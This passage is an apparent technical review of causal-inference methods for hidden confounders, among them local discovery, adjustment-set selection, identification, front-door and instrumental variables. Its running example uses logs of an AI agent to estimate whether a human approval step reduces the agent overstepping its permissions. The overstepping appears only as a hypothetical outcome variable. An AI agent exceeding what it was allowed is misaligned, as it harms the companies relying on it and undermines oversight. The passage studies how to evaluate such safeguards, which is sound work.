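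In the running example with R hidden and correct tests, LoCaLS visits T, A, C, W and D. It skips L and N because the arrowheads at L rule out a causal path from either to T. It returns the four edges given above, with circles at A, C and W. The circles are correct because the logs do not determine whether approval causes overstepping or only shares a cause with it. An algorithm that assumed causal sufficiency would report A → T as a causal effect.

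### Evidence for LoCaLS

Li and colleagues first tested LoCaLS on random graphs of 20 to 200 variables. Each variable was a linear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. They hid 5% of the variables and used another 5% to decide which records entered the data. For each setting, they generated 50 datasets of 1,000 records.

With 200 variables, LoCaLS needed fewer than 1,000 independence tests, while most of the other methods needed several thousand to tens of thousands. Finding one blanket among the 180 recorded variables takes 179 tests, so LoCaLS can have visited at most about five variables per target. On the edges at the target, it was as accurate as algorithms that learn the whole graph, or more so. It was clearly more accurate than earlier local algorithms, none of which allowed for both hidden causes and selection.

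Accuracy fell for every method as the graphs became denser and as the share of hidden variables grew. When Li and colleagues raised the number of hidden variables from 5 to 20 in a test with 100 recorded variables, LoCaLS lost accuracy like the other methods but remained more accurate than they did. Raising the number of selection variables from 5 to 20 had the same effect. An operator can't measure the share of hidden causes in a real deployment, so they will find it hard to know which of these results applies.

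On LINK, a benchmark network with 724 variables, LoCaLS needed a few thousand tests and finished within seconds. Its error around the target stayed low for sample sizes from 1,000 to 4,000 records. LINK's graph comes from a real application, but the data were again simulated with linear effects and Gaussian noise.

The best evidence from real data comes from experiments on melanoma cells, in which biologists disabled individual genes and measured the effects. Li and colleagues learned the structure around one gene, B2M, using only data from undisturbed cells. They then counted how many of the predicted causal marks the experiments supported, treating a mark as supported if disabling one gene changed the activity of the other. They compared LoCaLS with L-MARVEL, which learns the whole graph and allows for hidden causes, and with GraN-LCS, a local method that doesn't allow for hidden causes.

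| Cells | LoCaLS | L-MARVEL | GraN-LCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown with immune cells | 91% | 54% | 33% |
| Treated with interferon | 70% | 52% | 33% |
| Untreated | 57% | 50% | 47% |

These results are encouraging for the first two groups of cells but much less so for the third. The score measures how many of a method's claims the experiments supported, so a method could score well while missing most of the true links. With more than 1,000 genes, LoCaLS also needed 50,000 to 886,000 tests, although L-MARVEL needed 6 to 74 times as many.

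None of these datasets resembles the logs of an AI agent. Total conditioning works with continuous data but, as explained earlier, not when many variables are on-or-off. The operator could find the blankets with IAMB instead, since the guarantees of LoCaLS depend on having the right blankets, not on how they are found. But rare outcomes would still make learning difficult, and the tests for hidden causes would add to the difficulty.

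### Visible edges

Even if LoCaLS established the arrow A → T, the two variables could still share a hidden cause. In 2008, Jiji Zhang gave a condition under which an arrow rules out a hidden common cause, and called such an arrow visible. In the simplest case, A → T is visible if some third variable has an edge with an arrowhead at A and is not adjacent to T. A more general version allows a chain of colliders that leads into A, as long as every collider in the chain is a parent of T.

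C can play this role in the running example. If R existed, C and T would remain associated no matter which variables the operator held fixed, so the graph would need an edge between them. If C and T are instead independent once approval is fixed, R cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out every other hidden common cause of A and T, if faithfulness holds.

The operator also has to know that approval does not cause the compliance rule. In the original example, the logs alone can't establish this, but the order of events can, because a company adopts the rule before the session starts. The logs would be enough on their own if they contained a second, independent influence on approval, such as the customer's industry. The two influences would form a collider at A, which would supply the arrowheads. According to Li, earlier work proved that this pattern, called a Y-structure, remains valid under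 selection bias.

An arrow that is not visible does not prove that a hidden cause exists. C and T could remain associated because the rule affects overstepping directly, for example if the agent reads the rule and becomes more cautious.

The more dangerous mistake is to treat an edge as visible because the test had too little data. With the earlier figures for R and the compliance rule, a log of 10,000 sessions can easily be too small to reveal the association between C and T given approval. The operator might then conclude that nothing confounds approval and overstepping, and take the misleading raw comparison as proof that approval does harm. Before relying on a visible edge, the operator should check that the test could have detected an association large enough to matter. If the rule has only a small effect on approval, detecting the association can require a very large log.

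### Testing a graph that someone has drawn

An operator who knows the system well may prefer to draw the graph, including suspected hidden causes, and test it against the logs. If there are no hidden causes, this takes about one test per variable, to check that the variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its parents are held fixed. When some parents are hidden, the operator can't hold them fixed and so can't run these tests.

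In *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies*, Jeong, Ejaz and colleagues show how to test a variable by holding fixed the other members of its district and the recorded parents of the whole district, instead of the variable's hidden parents. Some variables need several tests because different parts of a district can each imply a separate independence.

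Suppose the operator draws the running example with R as a hidden cause of A and T. T's district then contains A, and apart from A itself, the recorded parents of T and A are C and W. The graph implies that T is independent of the customer's plan and of network faults, given A, C and W. Similar tests for the other variables bring the total to six. A graph without R also has six tests, and five are the same. The sixth is stricter, because T must be independent of C as well as of the plan and network faults, given only A and W. The choice between the two graphs therefore depends on the same association between C and T that determines whether A → T is visible.

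A test of this kind can reject a graph but cannot confirm it. A graph with no R and a direct arrow from C to T implies the same independences as the graph with R, so no amount of log data could distinguish them. The operator has to use knowledge of the deployment to decide whether the rule could affect the agent directly.

The method can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In one example with seven recorded variables, the graph implies 753 independences, and Jeong and colleagues show that testing five of them is enough. In general, a graph with n recorded variables can imply on the order of 4ⁿ independences, while their method needs at most on the order of n · 2ˢ tests, where s is the size of the largest district. With 20 variables and districts of up to three, this is about 160 tests instead of about a trillion. The saving shrinks when one hidden cause affects many recorded variables.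 For example, an unannounced model update that affected 15 of the 20 variables could put those 15 in one district and raise the limit to about 650,000 tests.

### Testing for a hidden cause with two regressions

An operator with no graph and only one dataset can also look for signs of confounding in the relation between a treatment and its outcome. *Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) fits the same flexible regression twice, with the treatment and the recorded common causes as inputs. The first fit weights all records equally, and the second gives more weight to records with large input values. The test then compares the two sets of coefficients.

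If the regression has the right form and no relevant variable is missing, it should estimate the same function with or without the weights. A hidden cause adds to the outcome a component that varies with the treatment. If the regression cannot reproduce that component exactly, the best fit depends on which records get the most weight, and the weighted and unweighted coefficients differ by more than chance would explain.

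The method assumes that the noise and the hidden cause add to the outcome rather than change the effect of the treatment, that the data are not Gaussian, and that the regression can represent the true effect of the inputs. If the regression can't represent that effect, the two fits may differ even when there is no hidden cause.

The test can also make the opposite error and miss a hidden cause. Chen and colleagues present a theorem that the coefficients agree only if there is no hidden cause, but the proof assumes that a hidden cause leaves the regression with the wrong form. A regression flexible enough to fit the confounded relation gives the same coefficients under both weightings. This always happens when there are a few on-or-off variables and the regression makes a separate estimate for each combination of their values. In the running example, the risk is 5.0% with approval and 3.6%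 without it however one weights the sessions, so the test could not detect R.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on records of twin births, keeping the real background variables but simulating the treatment and outcome. With 1,000 records and no hidden cause, the test gave no false alarms in 30 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. It detected strong confounding more than 95% of the time. An older test that assumes linear effects often raised false alarms on the same data because it flagged curved relations as confounding. However, Chen and colleagues' own test did no better than chance at the weakest level of confounding they report. The simulated outcome was also a sum of squares, which a polynomial regression can fit exactly, and it may not fit a real outcome as well.

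For agent logs, this test is more promising for continuous measures, such as session length or the number of files changed, than for violations recorded only as yes or no. Other tests for hidden causes compare environments, so they need data from more than one deployment or period.

### Tracing a failure despite hidden causes

Most methods that use data to trace a failure to its source assume no hidden causes. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (Caetano, Arone and Maciel, June 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, PAG-RCA, pools data from before and during the failure and adds a variable that marks which period each data point comes from. It then runs FCI with the restriction that nothing can cause the marker.

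For each metric, PAG-RCA takes the possible parents from the partial ancestral graph, holds them fixed, and estimates how much the failure changed the metric's distribution. If the circles in the graph leave this change undetermined, the method calculates an upper and a lower limit for each period and uses the shift in whichever limit changed more between periods. It ranks the metric with the largest change first.

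Caetano and colleagues tested PAG-RCA on memory leaks in five services of the Sock Shop application. RCD and RCG, two of the methods they compared it with, use the same period marker but assume that there are no hidden causes. Averaged over the five services, each method found the true source this often:

| Method | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAG-RCA | 48% | 80% | 88% |
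| RCD | 32% | 52% | 56% |
| RCG | 20% | 72% | 96% |
| BARO | 16% | 56% | 100% |

PAG-RCA was the best at ranking the source first, but not at including it in the top five. Its results varied widely between services. It ranked the source first in every failure of the Carts service but in no failure of the User service. Caetano and colleagues write that it placed the source in the top three for the Payment service, but their results show that it did so in only 20% of cases. Every score is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each service had only about five failures.

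The comparison with BARO is doubtful because Caetano and colleagues describe BARO as a method that learns a causal graph, but the BARO that Pham and colleagues evaluated doesn't use one. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on Sock Shop, BARO ranked the right service first in 74% of failures.

Caetano and colleagues also simulated cascading failures in two power grids. In the larger grid, with 41 lines, PAG-RCA ranked the first line to fail at the top in 43% of cases, compared with 21% for the next best methods. In the smaller grid, with 20 lines, it did only slightly better than RCD, at 48% compared with 46%. Together with the Sock Shop results, this is modest evidence that allowing for hidden causes helps.

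PAG-RCA allows hidden causes to link the recorded metrics, but it assumes that the failure started in one of those metrics. This assumption is wrong when the failure starts because customers give the agent riskier work. In the earlier example, approval became more common and the observed risks rose, although the agent was unchanged. PAG-RCA can rank only what the logs contain, so it would rank approval first and overstepping second. The engineers would then check the approval settings first, although it was the tasks that had changed.

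## Choosing what to adjust for when estimating an effect

An operator who knows where a problem started still has to work out whether a safeguard would reduce it. For the approval step, the operator needs the difference between P(T | do(A = on)) and P(T | do(A = off)). The operator can estimate this difference from the logs by adjusting for other variables, but only if they choose the right ones.

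### The back-door criterion

A back-door path connects the treatment (the variable someone might change, here approval) to the outcome, and starts with an arrow into the treatment. A set of recorded variables Z meets Pearl's back-door criterion if:

- Z contains no direct or indirect effect of the treatment
- Z blocks every back-door path

The adjustment formula then holds with Z in place of the single common cause used earlier. When task riskiness (R) affects both approval (A) and overstepping (T), the only back-door path is A ← R → T. If R were recorded, adjusting for it alone would satisfy the criterion and recover the true reduction of 2.5 percentage points, from 6.0% to 3.5%.

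Suppose the operator also adjusts for the log anomaly (L) because it predicts T. L is an effect of T, and therefore also of approval. With the log's earlier figures, the formula gives 3.7% with approval and 5.1% without, so the apparent reduction shrinks to 1.4 points. Approval prevents anomalies by preventing violations, so comparing only sessions with the same log entry removes part of approval's effect. Adjusting for the whole Markov blanket of T, which is the right set for predicting T, can therefore give a wrong estimate of the effect.

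The formula requires overlap, meaning sessions with both settings of approval at every combination of values of Z. Even when this requirement is met, the data may include too few sessions with one of the settings for a precise estimate. Suppose half of 10,000 sessions involve risky tasks, and approval is off in only 1% of those. Then only 50 risky sessions lack approval, and about five of them contain a violation. The estimated violation risk for these 50 sessions has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. Because risky tasks make up half of all sessions, this contributes 2.1 points to the standard error of the overall effect, almost as much as the effect itself. The operator could restrict the estimate to ordinary tasks, where both settings are common, but would then learn nothing about the effect on risky ones.

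### Three ways to estimate the effect

If R is the only adjustment variable, the operator can count violations in four groups. Adjusting for many variables would leave most groups nearly empty, so the operator would need a statistical model.

Outcome regression models the risk of T given approval and Z. The operator uses the model to predict every session's risk with approval on, whatever its actual setting, and averages the predictions. The operator then does the same with approval off and takes the difference between the two averages. The estimate is wrong if the model has the wrong form. Where overlap is thin, the model also extrapolates from other sessions, and the operator can't tell this from the result.

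Weighting instead uses a model of the approval decision. Each session gets a weight of one divided by the probability, given Z, of the approval setting it received. In 1,000 sessions, approval is on in 400 risky ones, which contain 24 violations, and in 100 ordinary ones, which contain one. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 for these risky sessions and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 for the ordinary ones. The weighted count is 24 · 1.25 + 1 · 5 = 35 violations per 1,000, the correct 3.5%. When overlap is thin, some weights become very large. If approval were off in only 1% of risky tasks, each risky session with approval off would have a weight of 100.

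A doubly robust estimator takes the regression's average prediction and adds the weighted average of the regression's errors. Suppose a crude regression ignores R and predicts a risk of 5.0% for every session with approval on. With correct weights, its average error is −1.5 points, and adding this gives 3.5%. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the errors still average zero, so adding them leaves the estimate correct. With enough data, the estimate is therefore correct if either the regression or the weights are right, but it may be wrong if neither is.

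None of the three can correct for a badly chosen Z. If the operator adjusts for the compliance rule (C) because R is missing, all three will converge on the same misleading answer.

### Finding a valid set without a graph

An operator without a causal graph cannot list the back-door paths, but the data can sometimes show that a set blocks them all. Suppose R is on record. Two test results involving C are then enough to show that R is a valid adjustment set:

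1. With R fixed, C and T are associated.
2. With both R and A fixed, C and T are independent.

The first result means that some open path leads from C to T, and the second means that every such path runs through A. If a back-door path between A and T were still open, A would be a collider between C and that path, so holding A fixed would connect them and leave C and T associated. The argument assumes faithfulness and that C is not an effect of approval. It extends the idea of a visible edge, with R held fixed throughout. If R is not on record, no set passes both tests, and the search correctly finds nothing.

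In 2013, Entner, Hoyer and Spirtes built an exhaustive search, known as EHS, on this rule. With 20 candidate variables, EHS may have to try each one as C with every subset of the other 19, which is about 10 million combinations. If the search could stay within a blanket of six variables, there would be 192.

*Local search for efficient causal effect estimation* (2020) introduced an early local version, CEELS, which relies on a "COSO variable". This variable directly affects the treatment, or shares a hidden cause with it, but has no direct link to the outcome. *Towards unique and unbiased causal effect estimation from data with hidden variables* (2020) gives the example of family influence, which causes people to smoke but does not directly cause lung cancer. C is a COSO variable for approval. A COSO variable need not be an instrument, because it may also affect the outcome through variables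 other than the treatment. If the compliance rule also led companies to restrict write permission, C would no longer be an instrument but would still be a COSO variable.

CEELS searches only around the treatment and the outcome. According to *Data-Driven Causal Effect Estimation Based on Graphical Causal Modelling* (2022), this makes it faster than LV-IDA, an earlier method that learns a whole ancestral graph first. But it can miss valid adjustment sets. *Local Covariate Selection for Average Causal Effect Estimation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small graph in which CEELS finds no set even though a COSO variable is present.

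*Local Learning for Covariate Selection in Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) proposed LSAS, which learns the Markov blankets of the treatment and the outcome. It takes the variable that serves as C from the treatment's blanket and the adjustment set from the outcome's blanket. It reports an effect, no effect, or that neither can be determined from the data. Unlike CEELS, LSAS always finds a valid adjustment set when the data can confirm one, provided that its tests are correct and its assumptions hold.

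Both methods allow hidden common causes but make the pretreatment assumption that neither the treatment nor the outcome affects any candidate variable. An operator can easily exclude L for violating this assumption, but other violations are less obvious. Suppose approval and riskiness affect overstepping only through the number of changes the agent attempts (M), so that A → M ← R and M → T. The blanket of T then contains M but not R. M is an effect of approval, so LSAS can't find a valid set there, although R would be one. LSAS could even return a wrong result, because A and T are independent once M is fixed, which under the pretreatment assumption would mean that approval has no effect. Similarly, in one of Liu and colleagues' graphs, the outcome's blanket contains only two variables, both on a causal path from the treatment, while the treatment's blanket contains a valid set.

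### Sorting variables by their role

LDP, which Maasch, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Local Discovery by Partitioning*, introduced, drops the pretreatment assumption. Its inputs are the treatment, the outcome, the candidate variables and an independence test. The operator must know that the outcome does not cause the treatment, and the two must be associated. LDP sorts the candidates by how they relate to this pair, with categories such as confounders, instruments, and variables related to the outcome but not the treatment. In the running example with R on record and correct tests, it works as follows:

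1. Network faults (N) are independent of both A and T, so LDP sets N aside.
2. Write permission (W) and the customer's plan (D) are independent of A, but become associated with it once T is fixed. LDP labels them as related only to the outcome.
3. L is associated with W, so LDP discards it as a variable that comes after treatment.
4. Fixing A and R makes C independent of T, but fixing A and C does not make R independent of T. C and R are also independent of each other until A is fixed. LDP therefore labels R a confounder and C an instrument.
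5. As a final check, LDP confirms that C is independent of T given A and R, and returns R as the adjustment set.

The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of candidates, and most tests hold only one or two variables fixed. But LDP needs at least one variable like W, as well as instruments such that every confounder is independent of at least one of them. LDP allows hidden common causes as long as these conditions hold and the recorded variables contain a valid set.

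Maasch and colleagues tested this with a graph of 18 candidate variables, hiding one common cause at a time. In six of the eight cases, a valid set still existed, and LDP found one in 99.5% of 600 runs with 50,000 records each. In the other two, no valid set existed, and the final check correctly failed. They also hid two or three causes at a time and gave LDP error-free test results to work from. It missed an existing set in 6% of these cases but gave a warning every time. On Mildew, a benchmark network with 31 candidates, LDP ran 1,400 to 2,500 times as fast as the PC algorithm.

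The warning is useful, but LDP is poorly suited to rare outcomes. Its second step depends on the association between A and W once T is fixed, which was barely detectable in 100,000 sessions in the original example. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2026) also shows that LDP may report an effect as unidentifiable when the data could establish that it is zero.

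### The direct effect of a treatment

A related method, LD3, estimates only the direct effect of the treatment, with everything between the treatment and the outcome held fixed. Maasch, Gan and colleagues designed it to check whether a protected attribute, such as race, directly affects a decision (*Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, 2024).

LD3 takes the same inputs as LDP, but the outcome must have no recorded effects, so the operator would first have to remove L. It sets aside variables that are unrelated to either the treatment or the outcome, linked to the outcome only through the treatment, or related only to the outcome. It then tests whether each remaining candidate is still associated with the outcome when everything else relevant is held fixed, and repeats the test for the variables related only to the outcome. If the tests are correct, it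 returns all the outcome's parents other than the treatment, which are R and W in the running example. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

LD3's guarantee holds as long as no hidden variable is a parent of the outcome. R is a hidden parent of the outcome T, so the guarantee fails in the case that worries the operator. LD3 also estimates the direct effect, which can be the wrong quantity. If companies with approval turned on grant write permission more freely, LD3 holds permission fixed and leaves out the risk added by the extra permission. A company deciding on an approval policy needs the total effect, which includes that risk.

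LD3 recovered every parent in 90 random graphs of 5 to 500 variables when its independence tests were error-free. Maasch and colleagues then applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, and to liver transplant allocation. They estimated the effects with double machine learning, which combines flexible models of the treatment and the outcome. The comparison methods took 46 to 5,870 times as long, and Maasch and colleagues judged the causes they found less plausible. The true causal graph is unknown for these data, so the gain in speed is better established than the gain in accuracy.

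### Searching the treatment's blanket

Liu and colleagues' own method, LCS, drops both the pretreatment assumption and causal sufficiency. It relies on a theorem that if any set of recorded variables is valid for adjustment, some subset of the treatment's Markov blanket is valid too. Given the treatment, the outcome and the other recorded variables, LCS proceeds as follows:

1. Learn the treatment's blanket and the partial ancestral graph around it.
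2. Within the blanket, look for an auxiliary variable and an adjustment set that pass the two tests that C and R passed earlier. Exclude possible effects of the treatment from the adjustment set.
3. If there are none, check whether every edge at the treatment has a definite mark at the treatment's end. If so, adjust for the treatment's parents and some of its possible parents.
4. Otherwise, look for evidence of no effect. This could be a set that makes the treatment and outcome independent, or an auxiliary variable that is associated with the treatment but not with the outcome when the same set is fixed.
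5. If all these rules fail, report that the independences in the data cannot settle the question.

In the running example, the blanket of A contains C, R, T and W, and step 2 identifies R as an adjustment set. If R is hidden, LCS reports that it cannot determine the effect.

LCS can also succeed where both CEELS and LDP return nothing. Suppose there is no compliance rule, and a manager's unrecorded caution affects both approval (A) and the number of tools the agent gets (K). K affects overstepping (T), and a software default (S) affects K. The graph is S → K ↔ A, with K → T and A → T. K is a valid adjustment set because it blocks the only back-door path. S has no direct link to A, so it is neither a COSO variable nor an instrument, but LCS can still use it. With K fixed, S is associated with T because K is a collider between S and A, and A affects T. With A fixed as well, the association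 disappears. Liu and colleagues give a graph of this kind. It satisfies the pretreatment assumption, so a violation of that assumption does not explain why the earlier methods fail.

Another of their graphs shows why step 3 is necessary. In it, the only valid set the method can use consists of a single variable, which is also the only suitable auxiliary variable. The variable cannot be used for both purposes in the same test, so step 2 finds nothing.

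Liu and colleagues present LCS as sound and complete, meaning that, with correct tests, it never returns an invalid set and always finds a valid one whenever the data can confirm one. Parts of the argument need more checking. The theorem behind step 3 assumes that the effect is identifiable, but the published algorithm does not specify how to check this first. The completeness proof also sets aside one case partly because it is "even less likely". LCS does not allow for selection bias, and the number of tests can grow exponentially with the size of the blanket.

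In one test with real data, Liu and colleagues tried to recover the effect of a job training programme on participants' earnings, which a randomised experiment had put at $886. They used 2,936 records with 10 variables, and the comparison group came from a survey.

| Method | Estimated effect | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|
| EHS | $931 | 1,732 |
| LSAS | $989 | 176 |
| CEELS | $683 | 183 |
| LDP | −$13,598 | 61 |
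| LCS | $855 | 303 |

LCS came closest, but its error of $31 is not much smaller than EHS's $45, and the comparison has no standard errors. LDP's failure is the clearest result, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to unstable selection of the adjustment set.

They also estimated the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birth weight from 4,642 births, after adding a variable that smoking affects. LCS came closest to the reduction of 200 to 250 grams found in earlier research. In simulations with hidden causes, its error was usually the lowest or close to it. But all the simulated effects were linear with Gaussian noise, and none of the tests involved a rare yes-or-no outcome.

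### Valid sets and efficient sets

Valid adjustment sets can differ in how much data they need. In the original example, without R, the operator could get the right answer by adjusting for nothing, for C or for W. Measuring the effect of approval at four standard errors would take about 3,200 sessions with no adjustment, 3,100 when adjusting for W, and 8,800 when adjusting for C. Adjusting for C takes more sessions because C determines approval so strongly that each of its groups contains few sessions with one of the two settings. Adjusting for W saves few sessions because W explains little of the variation in T. Violations are rare and hard to predict at any level of permission.

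Adjusting for every available variable can make an estimate much less precise, even when the adjustment is valid. In the LD3 simulations, it gave estimates with about 8 to 10 times the variance in a linear model, and at least 12 times in a nonlinear one, compared with adjusting for the outcome's parents alone.

Many local methods adjust for the treatment's parents, which here means C. Schubert and colleagues developed LOAD to find the most efficient set instead, the one whose estimate has the lowest variance in large samples. It takes two variables, without being told which affects the other, and works in four steps:

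1. Learn the structure around both variables and determine which, if either, is the cause.
2. Check whether the effect is identifiable. For each neighbour of the treatment whose arrow could point either way, this requires the neighbour to be independent of the outcome given its own parents and the treatment.
3. Find every possible effect of the treatment.
4. Remove those effects, apart from the outcome, and learn the structure around the outcome again. Its parents, apart from the treatment, are the most efficient set.

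In the original example, LOAD would return W. If the effect is not identifiable, it returns several possible parent sets, each of which gives a possible effect. LOAD is sound and complete if its tests are correct, but it assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that there are no hidden common causes.

On simulated linear data with 10,000 records, LOAD found the most efficient adjustment set almost every time. It did much worse on yes-or-no data. On Andes, a benchmark with 223 such variables, its sets scored an F1 of 0.05, although every other method scored zero. LOAD still had the smallest average error in the estimated effect, at 0.002 compared with 0.004 for the next best methods. It used about 3,000 tests, while PC used 69,000.

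| Method | Can handle variables that the treatment affects | Hidden common causes | Result if its tests are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEELS | No | Allowed | A valid set, but may miss one |
| LSAS | No | Allowed | A valid set whenever the data can confirm one |
| LDP | Yes | Allowed under its two conditions | A valid set, but may miss one |
| LD3 | Yes, but not effects of the outcome | Allowed unless they directly affect the outcome | A valid set for the direct effect only |
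| LOAD | Yes | Not allowed | The most efficient set |
| LCS | Yes | Allowed | A valid set whenever the data can confirm one, if the proof holds |

When there are hidden common causes, there may be no single most efficient set, and Schubert and colleagues leave that case to future work. LCS stops at the first valid set it finds, and that set may be far from efficient. The categories that LDP learns help somewhat. Maasch and colleagues note that an operator can add variables like W to the confounders and still have a valid set, but they advise caution about adding instruments. Adjusting for an instrument can amplify any remaining bias, as adjusting for C did earlier when R was hidden.

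## Identifying or bounding an effect when adjustment fails

If nobody records task riskiness (R), no set of recorded variables blocks the back-door path between approval (A) and overstepping (T), so adjustment cannot recover the effect of approval. The operator may still be able to compute the effect another way, or at least put limits on its size.

### What makes an effect identifiable

An effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine its value. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, Shpitser and Pearl (2012) describe the usual way to prove that an effect is not identifiable, which is to find two causal models with the same graph that agree on the distribution of the recorded variables but give different effects.

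Suppose the log holds only A and T. In one model, riskiness (R) works as before, and approval lowers the risk of overstepping from 6.0% to 3.5%. In the other, R influences approval but not overstepping, and approval raises the risk from 3.6% to 5.0%. Both models fit the same graph, because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. Both also predict approval in half of all sessions, and a logged risk of 5.0% with approval and 3.6% without. We therefore couldn't tell from a log of A and T, however long, whether approval prevents 25 violations per 1,000 sessions or causes 14.

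### What a known graph can settle

When the graph is known, an algorithm can always determine whether an effect is identifiable. Unlike an ancestral graph, this graph may join two variables by both an arrow and a two-headed arrow. In 2002, Tian and Pearl showed that the effects of a variable on all the others are identifiable exactly when no chain of two-headed arrows leads from that variable to one of its own children. Shpitser and Pearl then gave a complete algorithm, called ID, for the effect on any chosen outcome. It returns a formula if the effect is identifiable and reports failure otherwise.

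Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, presents a modern version, which works as follows for the effect of A on T:

1. Keep T and every variable that affects T by a route that avoids A.
2. Split these variables into districts, using only the two-headed arrows among them.
3. For each district, return to the full graph and try to remove all the variables outside the district, one at a time. A variable is removable if no other variable is both an effect of it, direct or indirect, and linked to it by a chain of two-headed arrows. Removing a variable means treating it as set from outside, so the arrows into it disappear.
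4. If this works for every district, multiply the resulting factors and sum over the variables other than T. Otherwise, report that the effect is not identifiable.

The algorithm never has to backtrack, because each removal only deletes arrows and cannot prevent later removals. In the running example, it can remove every variable outside T's district except A. It fails because it cannot remove A, which causes T and shares the hidden cause R with it.

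Shpitser and Pearl call the structure that blocks identification a hedge. It consists of a group of variables that includes the treatment and a smaller group inside it that does not. Two-headed arrows connect the members of each group, and ordinary arrows lead from all of them to the same end variables, which are the outcome or causes of it. In the running example, the groups are {A, T} and {T}.

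The published hedge criterion was too strict, because it treated an effect as unidentifiable if a hedge existed for any subset of the treatments and outcomes. Shpitser gives a graph in which the effect of setting two variables together is identifiable, although the effect of setting just one of them is not. The criterion should consider only hedges for the effect in question, and the ID algorithm itself was already correct.

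ID needs a fully known graph, but a graph learned from logs may leave the arrow between approval and overstepping undecided. ID also uses only the graph, so when it fails, an additional assumption about how strongly the variables affect one another can still make the effect identifiable.

### A fully recorded mediator

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment acts. Suppose approval reduces violations only by making the agent submit a written plan before it acts, and let M now stand for such a plan. The graph is A → M → T, with R affecting both A and T. The agent submits a plan in 90% of sessions with approval and 10% of those without. The logs show these risks:

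| | Plan | No plan |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Approval off | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The front-door formula combines these figures:

P(T | do(A = a)) = Σ_m P(M = m | A = a) · Σ_a′ P(T | M = m, A = a′) · P(A = a′)

The inner sum gives the risk if someone set M directly. Approval is on in half of all sessions, so this risk is the average of each column, 3.2% with a plan and 6.3% without. Weighting these risks by how often each approval setting leads to a plan gives 0.9 · 3.2% + 0.1 · 6.3% = 3.5% with approval on and 0.1 · 3.2% + 0.9 · 6.3% = 6.0% with approval off. The calculation gives the true figures without using R.

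The formula works because R can influence the plan only through approval. Comparing sessions with the same approval setting therefore shows the effect of a plan, and comparing approval settings shows how approval changes how often each plan occurs. The ID algorithm finds the same formula by removing M first. A then no longer affects T, so ID can remove A too.

The formula has two demanding requirements. Approval must affect T only through the recorded mediator, and no unrecorded cause can affect both the mediator and either A or T. If a reviewer can also stop the agent halfway through its work, the first requirement fails, and the formula leaves out the violations that stopping it prevents. The operator could record these stops as a second mediator, but reviewers probably stop the agent more often on risky tasks, which would make R a hidden cause of that mediator as well.

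### The compliance rule as an instrument

Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Bounded, efficient and multiply robust estimation of average treatment effects*, list three basic conditions for an instrument. For the compliance rule (C), they mean that:

- C is associated with approval.
- C is independent of R.
- C has no effect on overstepping except through approval.

Suppose half of all sessions fall under the rule, and the rule has a stronger effect on approval than in the earlier example:

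| | Under the rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on, risky tasks | 95% | 65% |
| Approval on, ordinary tasks | 35% | 5% |
| Approval on, all tasks | 65% | 35% |
| Risk of T, all tasks | 3.925% | 4.675% |

The operator sees only the last two rows. Risky tasks are equally common with and without the rule, so the difference in risk must come from the difference in approval. Dividing one by the other gives the Wald ratio:

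(3.925% − 4.675%) ÷ (65% − 35%) = −0.75 ÷ 0.30 = −2.5 percentage points

This is the true average effect of approval, but the three basic conditions do not guarantee that the ratio will equal the true effect. Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen prove that it does if either the instrument's effect on the treatment or the treatment's effect on the outcome, measured in percentage points, is also the same for every value of the hidden cause.

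In the example, the condition on the instrument holds because the rule raises approval by 30 points for both kinds of task, and this makes the ratio exact. The condition on the treatment fails, since approval reduces the risk by 4 points for risky tasks and by 1 point for ordinary ones. If the rule instead raised approval by 40 points for risky tasks and 20 for ordinary ones, the ratio would be −3.0. If those two figures were swapped, it would be −2.0. The operator cannot check the further conditions in the logs, because they have no testable implications.

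The choice of scale matters too, because the rule adds 30 points in both cases but multiplies approval by about 1.5 for risky tasks and by 7 for ordinary ones. *The Multiplicative Quasi-Instrumental Variable Model* (2026) discusses models in which the instrument multiplies the chance of treatment by a factor that doesn't depend on the hidden cause. The running example would violate that assumption.

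Even when neither condition holds, if the rule never leads anyone to switch approval off, the ratio is the average effect in the sessions whose approval setting depends on the rule, here 30% of the total. *The Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model* (2025) explains that the same ratio can represent the effect in the whole population, among the treated, or in other groups, depending on which extra condition holds. A company considering extending the rule may care most about the sessions the rule changes, while one that plans to require approval everywhere needs the average over all sessions.

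Small violations of the basic conditions can cause large errors. If reading the rule makes the agent slightly more careful and lowers its risk by a further 0.3 points, the ratio becomes −3.5. If companies with riskier work adopt the rule more often, so that 55% of tasks under the rule are risky compared with 45% of the others, the ratio shrinks to −0.7.

The instrumental inequality is one check on the basic conditions. For a given approval setting, it adds the share of sessions under the rule that have this setting and a violation to the share of sessions without the rule that have this setting and no violation. If the instrument is valid, this sum cannot exceed 1, and neither can the sum with "violation" and "no violation" swapped. In the example, the largest of the four sums is 0.64. Because violations are rare, they barely affect these sums, which would stay well below 1 under either of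 the errors just described, so the check would not detect them.

The method also needs a lot of data. Measuring the effect at four standard errors would take about 47,000 sessions, compared with 7,600 if auditors had rated how risky each task was. With the earlier, weaker rule, which raised approval by 20 points, it would take more than 100,000 sessions. Because each company either has the rule or does not, the sessions would also have to come from many companies.

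### Two proxies of the hidden cause

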